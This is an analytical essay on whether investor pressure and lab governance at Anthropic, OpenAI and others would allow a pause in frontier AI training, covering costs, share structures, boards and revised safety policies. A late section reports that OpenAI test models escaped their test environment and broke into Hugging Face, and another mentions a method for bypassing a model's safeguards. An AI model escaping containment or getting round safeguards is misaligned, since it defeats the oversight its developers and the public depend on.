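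A short training pause probably wouldn't affect funding from Google or Amazon. Anthropic could meet its revenue targets with the models it already sells, and Amazon's milestones, as Zinner describes them, concern capacity rather than how the chips are used. But if a long pause reduced sales, Google could delay its money when Anthropic needed it most.

Broadcom has gone further by lending Anthropic the money to rent Broadcom's equipment. Under an agreement worth up to $42 billion, Anthropic can pay the quarterly fees with notes, a form of debt, instead of cash. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued in what the contract calls a "Breach Period". The interest is added to the debt, so Anthropic can save cash now but will owe more later. During a pause, it could use this arrangement to postpone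 much of its costs.

A supplier that owns shares also has reasons to be patient. If Amazon insisted on full payment and Anthropic collapsed, Amazon would lose a large customer as well as its investment. It booked a gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026. Other companies would lose too. Epoch AI found that outside lenders had provided roughly $35 billion to buy chip systems for Anthropic, and that Broadcom would support much of the debt, under certain conditions, if Anthropic stopped paying. Large creditors in this position often renegotiate.

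*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* puts the case against the partners most strongly, arguing that their contracts "are written around the brake never being pulled". That is fair for Google and Amazon, since Anthropic has to pay them whether or not it trains anything, but too strong for SpaceX. A contract to buy computing also doesn't oblige a lab to use it for training. Anthropic could use the same chips to serve customers or do safety research.

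### What a 90-day halt would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts are now detailed enough for a rough estimate of its quarterly costs. Mowshowitz's early figures for the third quarter of 2026, revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, imply costs of about $15 billion. In the amended filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which implies costs of $17.5 billion. But the higher figure includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. So $15 billion is probably closer to what the company paid out.

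Computing and infrastructure account for $9.9 billion of the $15 billion in quarterly costs, which leaves about $5.1 billion for everything else. The $70.7 billion due over the following 12 months comes to $17.7 billion a quarter. The estimate replaces the $9.9 billion with this amount, because adding it to the full $15 billion would count existing computing twice. Total costs then come to $22.8 billion a quarter.

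The table treats 90 days as one quarter. It assumes that Anthropic pays every bill in cash and on time, keeps all its staff, rents out no spare capacity and raises no new money. It also spreads the contract payments evenly over the year, although they will probably start lower and rise as suppliers deliver more capacity.

| 90 days | Revenue | Change in cash at third-quarter costs | Change in cash with contracted payments | Sales lost because of the halt |
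|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt and no growth | $17.0 billion | +$2.0 billion | −$5.8 billion | None |
| Training stops, sales continue | $17.0 billion | +$2.0 billion | −$5.8 billion | None at first |
| A finished model stays unreleased | $17.0 billion | +$2.0 billion | −$5.8 billion | Up to about $5.4 billion |
| Anthropic withdraws all current models | None | −$15.0 billion | −$22.8 billion | $17.0 billion |

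If its sales didn't grow, Anthropic would lose $5.8 billion in cash over the 90 days even without a pause. That shortfall comes from the contracts, and the company is counting on higher sales to cover it.

Stopping training would not add to the shortfall at first, and might reduce it. Anthropic manages its computing as a single pool, so it could move chips from training to serving customers. It could then do without some of the capacity it rents at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts and on which it spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter. But if Anthropic later lost sales to a competitor's better model, every 10% lost would cost it $1.7 billion a quarter.

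If a lab holds back a finished model, it loses the revenue the model would have brought in. The $5.4 billion in the table is the whole increase in Anthropic's sales between the second and third quarters. This is a high estimate for one model, because some of that growth came from customers using older models more.

Withdrawing every model for 90 days would cost far more, but Anthropic could survive it. The $22.8 billion loss would use up about a sixth of the $131.9 billion the company held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, or about a tenth if the roughly $105 billion from its listing and the private sale to strategic partners is included. The greater danger is that customers would not come back. Losing a third of them would cost Anthropic $5.7 billion in every later quarter.

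Anthropic could therefore pay its bills for 90 days without training, but not indefinitely. If its sales stayed at the third-quarter level, its other costs didn't rise and it paid for computing on the schedule in the S-1, it would lose about $23 billion in the first year and about $70 billion a year after that. Its roughly $237 billion would run out toward the end of 2030, though it could borrow or renegotiate before then.

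The contracts also make some kinds of caution more expensive for Anthropic than others. A short training pause costs little cash, but withdrawing a model that customers already depend on costs a great deal. Managers therefore have much less financial reason to ignore a danger they learn of before releasing a model than one they learn of afterward.

OpenAI would find the same pause harder because it still depends on funding rounds. If it had just stopped training, new investors might well refuse to invest or insist on a valuation below $1.25 trillion.

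### The suspension of June 2026

In the closest real case, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The order came on the evening of June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

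Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which someone used the method to find a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions by July 1 (dpa-AFX, *Anthropic Brings Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026), so the suspension lasted a little under three weeks. The department never explained the restrictions, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

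Nobody outside Anthropic seems to know how much revenue it lost. The company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter, which averages about $127 million a day, or $2.4 billion over 19 days. If 25% of that would have come from the two suspended models, and no customers switched to an older Claude model, the loss would be about $600 million, or 5% of the quarter's revenue. Many customers probably did switch, which would make the real loss smaller.

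The quarterly results don't show much damage. Anthropic had reportedly projected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter, and it beat that even though the suspension covered most of the quarter's last three weeks. Revenue rose another 47% in the third quarter, much less than the second quarter's growth. The suspension may have contributed to the slowdown, but Mowshowitz attributes it to other problems.

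These results suggest that the estimate for a finished model is too high. A loss of $5.4 billion over 90 days would be about $1.1 billion over 19 days. Anthropic could have lost that much and still beaten its projection only if the projection had been very cautious.

Investors' reaction is harder to measure because Anthropic had no public share price in June. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, asked whether the company's valuation of nearly $1 trillion took account of the government's power to switch off its best product overnight. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," the technology analyst David Linthicum told her. He expected the two sides to reconcile within 48 hours, which was too optimistic, and thought OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model. Five months later, investors paid a price that valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. They evidently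 didn't think the suspension had done lasting damage, although the company's growth over those months could have hidden a smaller effect.

The suspension also shows how one investor, which is also a supplier, behaved. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, but that stake didn't keep it quiet about a possible danger, and it helped bring about the shutdown. Press reports said that Amazon's researchers had found the weakness in Fable and that the company took it to the White House. Some reports added that Amazon told Anthropic first. Amazon may have been sincerely alarmed, but Linthicum pointed out that it also sells rival models, so it could gain from Anthropic's trouble.

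A voluntary pause could go differently from the one in June, when Anthropic could tell customers and investors that the government had forced it to act and that it disagreed. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* also points out that the order applied to models already on sale and did not stop Anthropic from building the next one. If managers chose to withdraw a model, they would have to explain why they had released it, and customers might worry about depending on the next one. But managers could also warn customers in advance and help them move to an older model, which Anthropic had no time to do on June 12.

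## Who can order a pause and who can overrule it

In June 2026 the government gave the order and Anthropic obeyed. A voluntary pause has to start with someone inside the lab, and the fourth premise of the argument from investor pressure is that nobody there could reliably resist that pressure. A lab is insulated from its investors if the people who favor a pause can order it, sustain it for as long as the danger lasts, and keep their jobs afterward. Sustaining a pause takes money and a staff willing to stay. They need to keep their jobs because investors who can dismiss them can appoint replacements who will end the pause.

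### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic has separated voting power from financial ownership by issuing different classes of stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the arrangement in detail.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
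| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Anthropic can sell any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%. Amazon and Google can't vote their Class N shares, which turn into Class A only if sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

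The founders must vote their single share as a group. If a majority of them can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If three founders wanted a pause, three opposed it and one abstained, the other shareholders, including outside investors, would in effect decide any general vote, including the election of three directors.

Class F disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so investors would need longer to replace its members.

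### The trust and the seventh director

When Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it gave the trustees the power to elect a gradually increasing number of the company's directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trustees now choose a majority of the board. They are independent of the company's managers and investors, according to Anthropic (2026), and they pick their own successors.

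Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic filed its S-1. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, chairs the trust. The others are Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them made a career in AI research, and Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, that choosing five people to oversee such important decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

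The trust also doesn't fully control its majority on the board. Ortutay reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors directly, while the founders can decide the election of three others. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are likely to control that committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on it. Nasdaq normally expects nominating committees to be independent but exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

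If the committee rejects the trust's candidate for the seventh seat, it can pass the decision to Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). It can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. This fits Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Only the trust can nominate, so they can't install their own candidate, but an empty seat would leave the board split three to three.

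Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, who studied the trust's structure with Idan Reiter, found that investors once had a more direct way to get rid of it. A supermajority could terminate the trust and remove the directors it had chosen. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports Fried's view that this "kill switch" made the arrangement workable, since trustees who feared removal would not go too far. But it also weakens a safety commitment, because the trustees would be most likely to back down when a pause was expensive. After the listing, outside investors probably can't use such a power alone, since any vote that includes Class F needs the founders' support.

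The trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can go to court to enforce the trust agreement. Other shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, and they must keep holding them throughout the case, as Sharma explains. At the IPO price, that would take a stake on the order of $100 billion. People who first bought shares in the IPO can't qualify until November 2027, however much they own. So if the trustees and founders agreed to ignore the agreement, probably nobody else could stop them.

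### A disputed release at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Sharma, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a new model's risk assessment and release plan are adequate. Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. If both men agree that the model is safe enough, the policy generally lets them release it, even if Anthropic's testers consider it dangerous.

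An exception applies when managers rely heavily on the argument that a model adds little risk because other companies' models are already dangerous. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the risk report. This lets the trustees veto the excuse that competition makes most tempting, but managers can avoid the veto by arguing instead that their own safeguards are good enough.

The testers would next have to rely on the board. Its safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both of them and a third director, Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. In late October the other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, and one seat was empty. If the board split three to three, it could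 not order a halt, and Dario Amodei could go ahead under the authority he already had. Before the listing he could also have broken the tie himself, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

To win the vote, the trust would probably have to fill the empty seat, either by getting a candidate past the nominating committee or by winning a vote among employees. That could take weeks, while managers can release a model in an afternoon. The trustees couldn't simply forbid the release, because Anthropic gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors have to remove them, "and they may not be able to remove a majority."

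Now suppose that Amodei wants to hold the model back and investors want it released. Outside shareholders can't outvote the founders, and the strategic partners have no votes. The trustees own no shares and would gain nothing by siding with investors. A full board could dismiss Amodei with four votes, but only two of the other directors are outside the trust's control, so at least two of the four whom the trust elects or nominates would have to vote against him. Anthropic's structure is therefore much better at protecting a pause the founders want than at imposing one they oppose.

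### The removal and return of Sam Altman

A board charged with protecting a lab's mission has openly confronted the lab's chief executive once, at OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit board controlled the company at the time, and investors had no vote on its members. On November 17, four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who lost his board seat and resigned from the company the same day.

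Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. On November 20 Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, signed the employees' letter. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

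The investors had no legal means of reversing the decision, but Microsoft could make the employees' threat to leave believable. It had the computing power and already held broad rights to OpenAI's technology, so people who left could have continued much the same work there. Without Microsoft's offer to hire them, hundreds of employees would have had to find jobs separately, and the board might have waited for them to calm down.

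Employees also had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy shares from them at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation early that year. The sale would probably have fallen through if Altman and most of the staff had left. But nearly everyone signed the letter, including people who had joined too recently to have much stock to sell. Many employees admired Altman, and many were angry that nobody would tell them what he had done wrong.

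That silence was the board's own mistake. A law firm that OpenAI later hired to review the episode found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, and that they had moved quickly without warning major partners or hearing Altman's side. One director, Helen Toner, has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Some employees might have supported the board if it had shown them evidence of this at the time.

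All three causes probably mattered. The employees' threat forced the reversal, and Microsoft made that threat credible. Because of the share sale, employees could lose money by supporting the board, and the board gave them no reason to accept that loss. But no one can say whether a better-prepared board would have won.

Nobody had proposed a pause when OpenAI's board fired a popular leader without explanation. A board that halted one release and published the test results would ask much less of employees. Still, OpenAI's directors had full legal authority to act and could not sustain their decision or keep their seats. That supports the premise that formal safeguards can fail under financial pressure, even when investors have no votes.

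Jesse Fried and Reiter find a similar pattern at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Its owner, Unilever, had agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors said they would not renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever gave the partner permanent rights the next year, and later spun off its ice cream business. At both companies, the directors ended up with the opposite of what they wanted. Fried said of OpenAI that "all the board members who cared about safety are gone."

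At Anthropic, employees now have a formal role in such a dispute, because they may have to decide who takes the seventh seat. Many own ordinary shares, which a long pause could make less valuable. According to Rijo, they lose their Class E voting stock if they join a competitor, but that stock has no financial value, so losing it would hardly deter a mass departure. Employees might also favor more caution than their managers do, as the Google workers who opposed Project Maven did, in which case a vote would help the trust.

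### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control when the company restructured in October 2025. A memorandum with California's attorney general lets the Foundation appoint and remove every director of the business. The memorandum also covers the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Stokel-Walker reports can demand changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

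A disputed release at OpenAI would begin much as it would at Anthropic. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release the model. But the Safety and Security Committee could stop the release without a vote of the company's board. If Altman defied the committee, the Foundation could replace the directors, and the new ones could dismiss him. The committee's stated power concerns releases, so a pause in training would probably need the board's support.

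These protections are stronger on paper than Anthropic's, but nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the directors would mostly have to discipline themselves. Jesse Fried, who told Gioino that Altman had selected the current directors, argues that they are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thinks the agreement is better than earlier proposals but told Stokel-Walker that with such overlap "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

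Delaware's attorney general obtained some separation between the two boards. The safety committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may sit only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI agreed to have at least one more director who sits only on that board within a year. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. He attends the company's board meetings but can't vote.

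The OpenAI Foundation has a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees lack. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $325 billion at the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion. A long pause could reduce the money the Foundation has for charity, so even directors who own no shares might hesitate to order one.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can act if OpenAI breaks its undertakings, an outside check that Anthropic's trust doesn't have. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of major changes to its governance. But the officials can agree to new terms, and Jesse Fried said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to change the agreement because its structure was making a listing difficult. Investors could then weaken the safeguards without a vote, by offering less for the shares.

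### xAI and the founder-controlled companies

Elon Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a legal form for companies with a public purpose. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change probably had little effect on whether xAI would pause, since public benefit law does little to require a pause. But it shows how easily a controlling owner can remove a legal commitment when no trust or attorney general has a say.

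xAI is now part of SpaceX, where Musk holds shares with extra votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes, according to Webull. Google's founders also have a majority at its parent company. Any of them could order a pause and stay in control afterward, and these companies have other businesses to pay for it. Nobody could make them pause, though, except perhaps a regulator or a very large number of employees.

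Investors have become used to such arrangements, so a lab can deny them a meaningful vote and still raise money. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies going public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with such structures have also outperformed comparable stocks in their first three years.

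### Does founder control free a lab from its investors?

Supporters of founder control say it lets a company follow its mission without worrying about next quarter's results. Meta offers some evidence for this. In 2022, as its shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value, the investor Brad Gerstner publicly urged Zuckerberg to limit spending on virtual reality to $5 billion a year. Meta's virtual reality division lost $13.7 billion that year and more in each of the next two. A chief executive without Zuckerberg's voting control might well have had to stop.

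Gerstner had also asked for large job cuts, and about two weeks later Meta announced that it would lay off 11,000 people. Zuckerberg may have planned this anyway, since advertising sales had weakened. But a falling share price affects even a founder nobody can fire, because a company pays its staff partly in stock and may need to sell more shares.

Anthropic's founders have a large personal interest in the share price. Each owned about 240 million Class A shares, according to the S-1, worth about $20 billion at the IPO price. A 10% fall would cost each of them $2 billion on paper. They have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces what they stand to lose but may not reduce the pressure to protect the share price by as much, since a founder who hopes to fund malaria treatment or safety research also wants the shares to be worth more. Because Class F would let the founders keep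 control after giving away nearly all their equity, they could separate their power from their wealth by giving the shares away early.

Anthropic will also need more capital. It will probably spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Investors without votes can still refuse to buy new shares, and Google can delay money tied to revenue targets. Founder control lets Anthropic's managers order a pause and stay in charge afterwards, but they also need money to sustain it. The IPO has provided enough for now.

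### Authority, money and consequences

Sharma proposes that boards and investors test a safety commitment by asking who has the authority to pause, whether the company has the money to sustain the delay, and what happens to managers who bypass the rules. The company should put that authority in writing in advance, including what evidence triggers a pause, what must change before work resumes, and who may override the pause. A chief executive should not be able to release the model before explaining the decision.

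OpenAI assigns authority more clearly than Anthropic, because its safety committee has explicit power to halt a release. Anthropic's policy names the officials who decide, but it is less clear who prevails if the board objects. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in the prospectus to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. At SpaceX and Meta the founder decides, which provides no check if the founder wants to go ahead.

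Sharma suggests that before the board approves a launch, the finance chief should estimate the cost of a 90-day delay to test whether the lab can afford one. Based on an estimate from its accounts, Anthropic could. Google and Meta could too, but OpenAI might struggle just before a funding round. If the board waits until the safety team raises an alarm, it will have to make the estimate when customers already expect the model.

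Both labs are weakest on consequences for breaches. Sharma wants any breach to go promptly to a board committee, with a plan to correct it and clear penalties for unauthorized overrides. OpenAI's history shows why such rules are needed. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before its joint safety board with OpenAI had approved it. The test became public only in 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to The New York Times. Microsoft at first denied the account, then confirmed it.

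Someone must also have the power to penalize a chief executive. OpenAI's Foundation has that power, but its directors would know what happened to the last board that dismissed Altman. At Anthropic, dismissing Amodei would take four votes on a full board of seven, and the trust can be sure of choosing only three of the directors.

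## How pause commitments have changed as funding grew

The people who can order a pause can usually also rewrite the promise to pause. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI has changed its promises less often, but in much the same direction.

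The changes test two steps in the argument about investor pressure: that keeping a safety commitment would sometimes disappoint investors, and that labs weaken their commitments as a result. Judging by their wording, the commitments have almost certainly weakened, but it is much harder to establish that investors were the reason.

### Anthropic's promise of 2023

The first version of the policy used a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Whenever a model became dangerous in a new way, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need the next level of protection against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if that protection isn't ready.

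Anthropic never made the pause a separate promise. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the company also reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. Employees seem to have considered the promise more binding than that. A longtime critic cited in the essay says they stated more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses tied to the mast.

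In 2023 Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary. Of its early commitments, this one conflicts most with how it later raised and spent money, since a company that keeps it can't sign contracts that only a fast-growing business could pay for. Version 3 contains no such promise. Anthropic could probably still afford 90 days without training, so it would have met the old standard for a short pause, but not for one lasting several years.

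### Smaller changes in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic kept the basic promise in version 2.0 (October 2024) but changed how it would decide whether a model had become dangerous. Its experts would now argue that a model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold, whereas the company had previously named specific tests in advance. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It said that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too strict, and that frequent rounds left its teams less time to improve the tests.

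Those explanations are reasonable, and Anthropic admitted at the time that it had broken its own rules in small ways, including by finishing one round of tests three days late. But SaferAI lowered the company's score because an outsider can check a fixed test more easily than an expert's argument.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May, it applied the ASL-3 safety level to a model for the first time. That month it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against skilled thieves among its own employees. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the central promise. Its summary describes the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

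The next threshold concerned models that could do AI research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it, but wrote that confidently ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult." Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole system of thresholds.

### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now among the industry recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Its own plans appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets are "not hard commitments but rather public goals."

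Anthropic still promises to delay training or release in two situations, and both depend on its competitors. If it has a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". It will also wait if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse.

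Neither promise covers a close race in which a competitor has weak safeguards. Suppose Anthropic and another lab are a month apart, and neither can show that its model is safe. Anthropic has no significant lead and no careful competitor to match, so its policy doesn't oblige it to wait. This is the situation the company is most likely to face. Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that leading US labs are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

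Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For instance, its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing didn't prove they were dangerous, and by the time a slower laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. Second, politicians in Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide the highest levels of protection alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

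Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the later safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favor, since a quiet redefinition would have attracted much less criticism.

Critics and defenders disagree less about the facts than about their importance. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI, confirms that earlier versions committed the company to pause, but finds that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the policy no longer sets conditions a model must meet before release, and that Anthropic has dropped the arrangements that kept it physically able to pause. GovAI's point is about the models of February 2026, while Mowshowitz is worried about later ones.

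Not every change since then has loosened the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic made clear that it could still pause in other situations, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. But because this is only a promise to consider a pause, nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it. Anthropic also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to demand outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

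### The threshold of November 2026

Anthropic revised its definition of the AI research threshold twice in the five months after version 3.0. It now considers the threshold met if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plays a substantial part in doubling the overall pace of progress. If progress from other sources slowed and AI only made up the difference, that would not count as a doubling. Whether the threshold has been met can still be disputed under this definition. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from figures in Anthropic's private August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling.

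On November 10, eight days before it priced its IPO, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones. At that point, the policy calls for measures including complete records of the company's AI development, tests of its models' aims, and ambitious security research, but it doesn't call for a halt.

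Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to show that it had the required safeguards or stop training, possibly in the same week that it was selling shares. This is the best evidence, though not proof, that an old commitment would have conflicted with what the company was telling investors. The safeguards might have been ready, and the old rules applied to existing models, not ones that Anthropic expected to build. When it dropped the promise in February, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet had to choose between pausing alone and letting less careful developers get ahead.

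### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's oldest commitment, in its 2018 charter, is to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

OpenAI is not known to have invoked this clause. Nobody else can force it to, because OpenAI judges both whether a competitor is close and whether that competitor shares its values. OpenAI may not accept that Anthropic qualifies, even though Anthropic describes itself as cautious and has often had the leading model, because the two companies have spent years criticizing each other's approach to safety. Keeping the promise would also mean giving up the business that OpenAI's investors have paid for. Investors in 2019 agreed in writing that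 this could happen, but later investors bought ordinary shares in a company with revenue targets.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling AI far more capable than people. It set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to do much of the work. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Both leaders resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

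OpenAI later told US senators that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company, not for one team. In the original announcement, OpenAI said many teams would contribute, which partly supports this. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to have kept its promise.

The pledge also took up a smaller share of OpenAI's computing capacity every year, because it covered a fifth of what the company had secured by mid-2023. OpenAI has put its capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the first figure is about 2% of the second, although "secured" may have included capacity on order. If managers still refused to provide the chips, a shortage seems a more likely reason than the pledge's eventual size, since safety researchers, researchers on new models and ChatGPT's users all needed the same machines.

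OpenAI's third promise is the Preparedness Framework. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would not release a model that still posed a "high" risk after safeguards, or further develop one whose remaining risk was "critical". In the second version, from April 2025, it added an exception. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

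This exception is narrower than Anthropic's 2026 changes because OpenAI would have to announce its use. But it creates a similar problem, because if every lab had such a clause, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

OpenAI has been rewriting the framework again since August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the breach, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Around the same time, OpenAI found early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might reach the framework's "critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI confirmed this on September 1 in *Path to Astra*, making Astra the first model it had placed at that level.

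OpenAI did not relax its safeguards in response. It limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, and its new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The safeguard changes of September 2026

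While OpenAI was adding restrictions, Anthropic was reducing the number its users encountered. In early September 2026, about eight weeks before publishing its S-1, Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos. It said its safeguards would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session. Customers had complained that the models refused legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*.

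The change may simply mean fewer false alarms. Suppose the old safeguards interrupted 1,000 biology questions, and only ten came from people with dangerous intentions. A better filter could let 850 of the harmless questions through and still catch all ten. The medical researchers among Anthropic's customers would then get their answers without any loss of safety.

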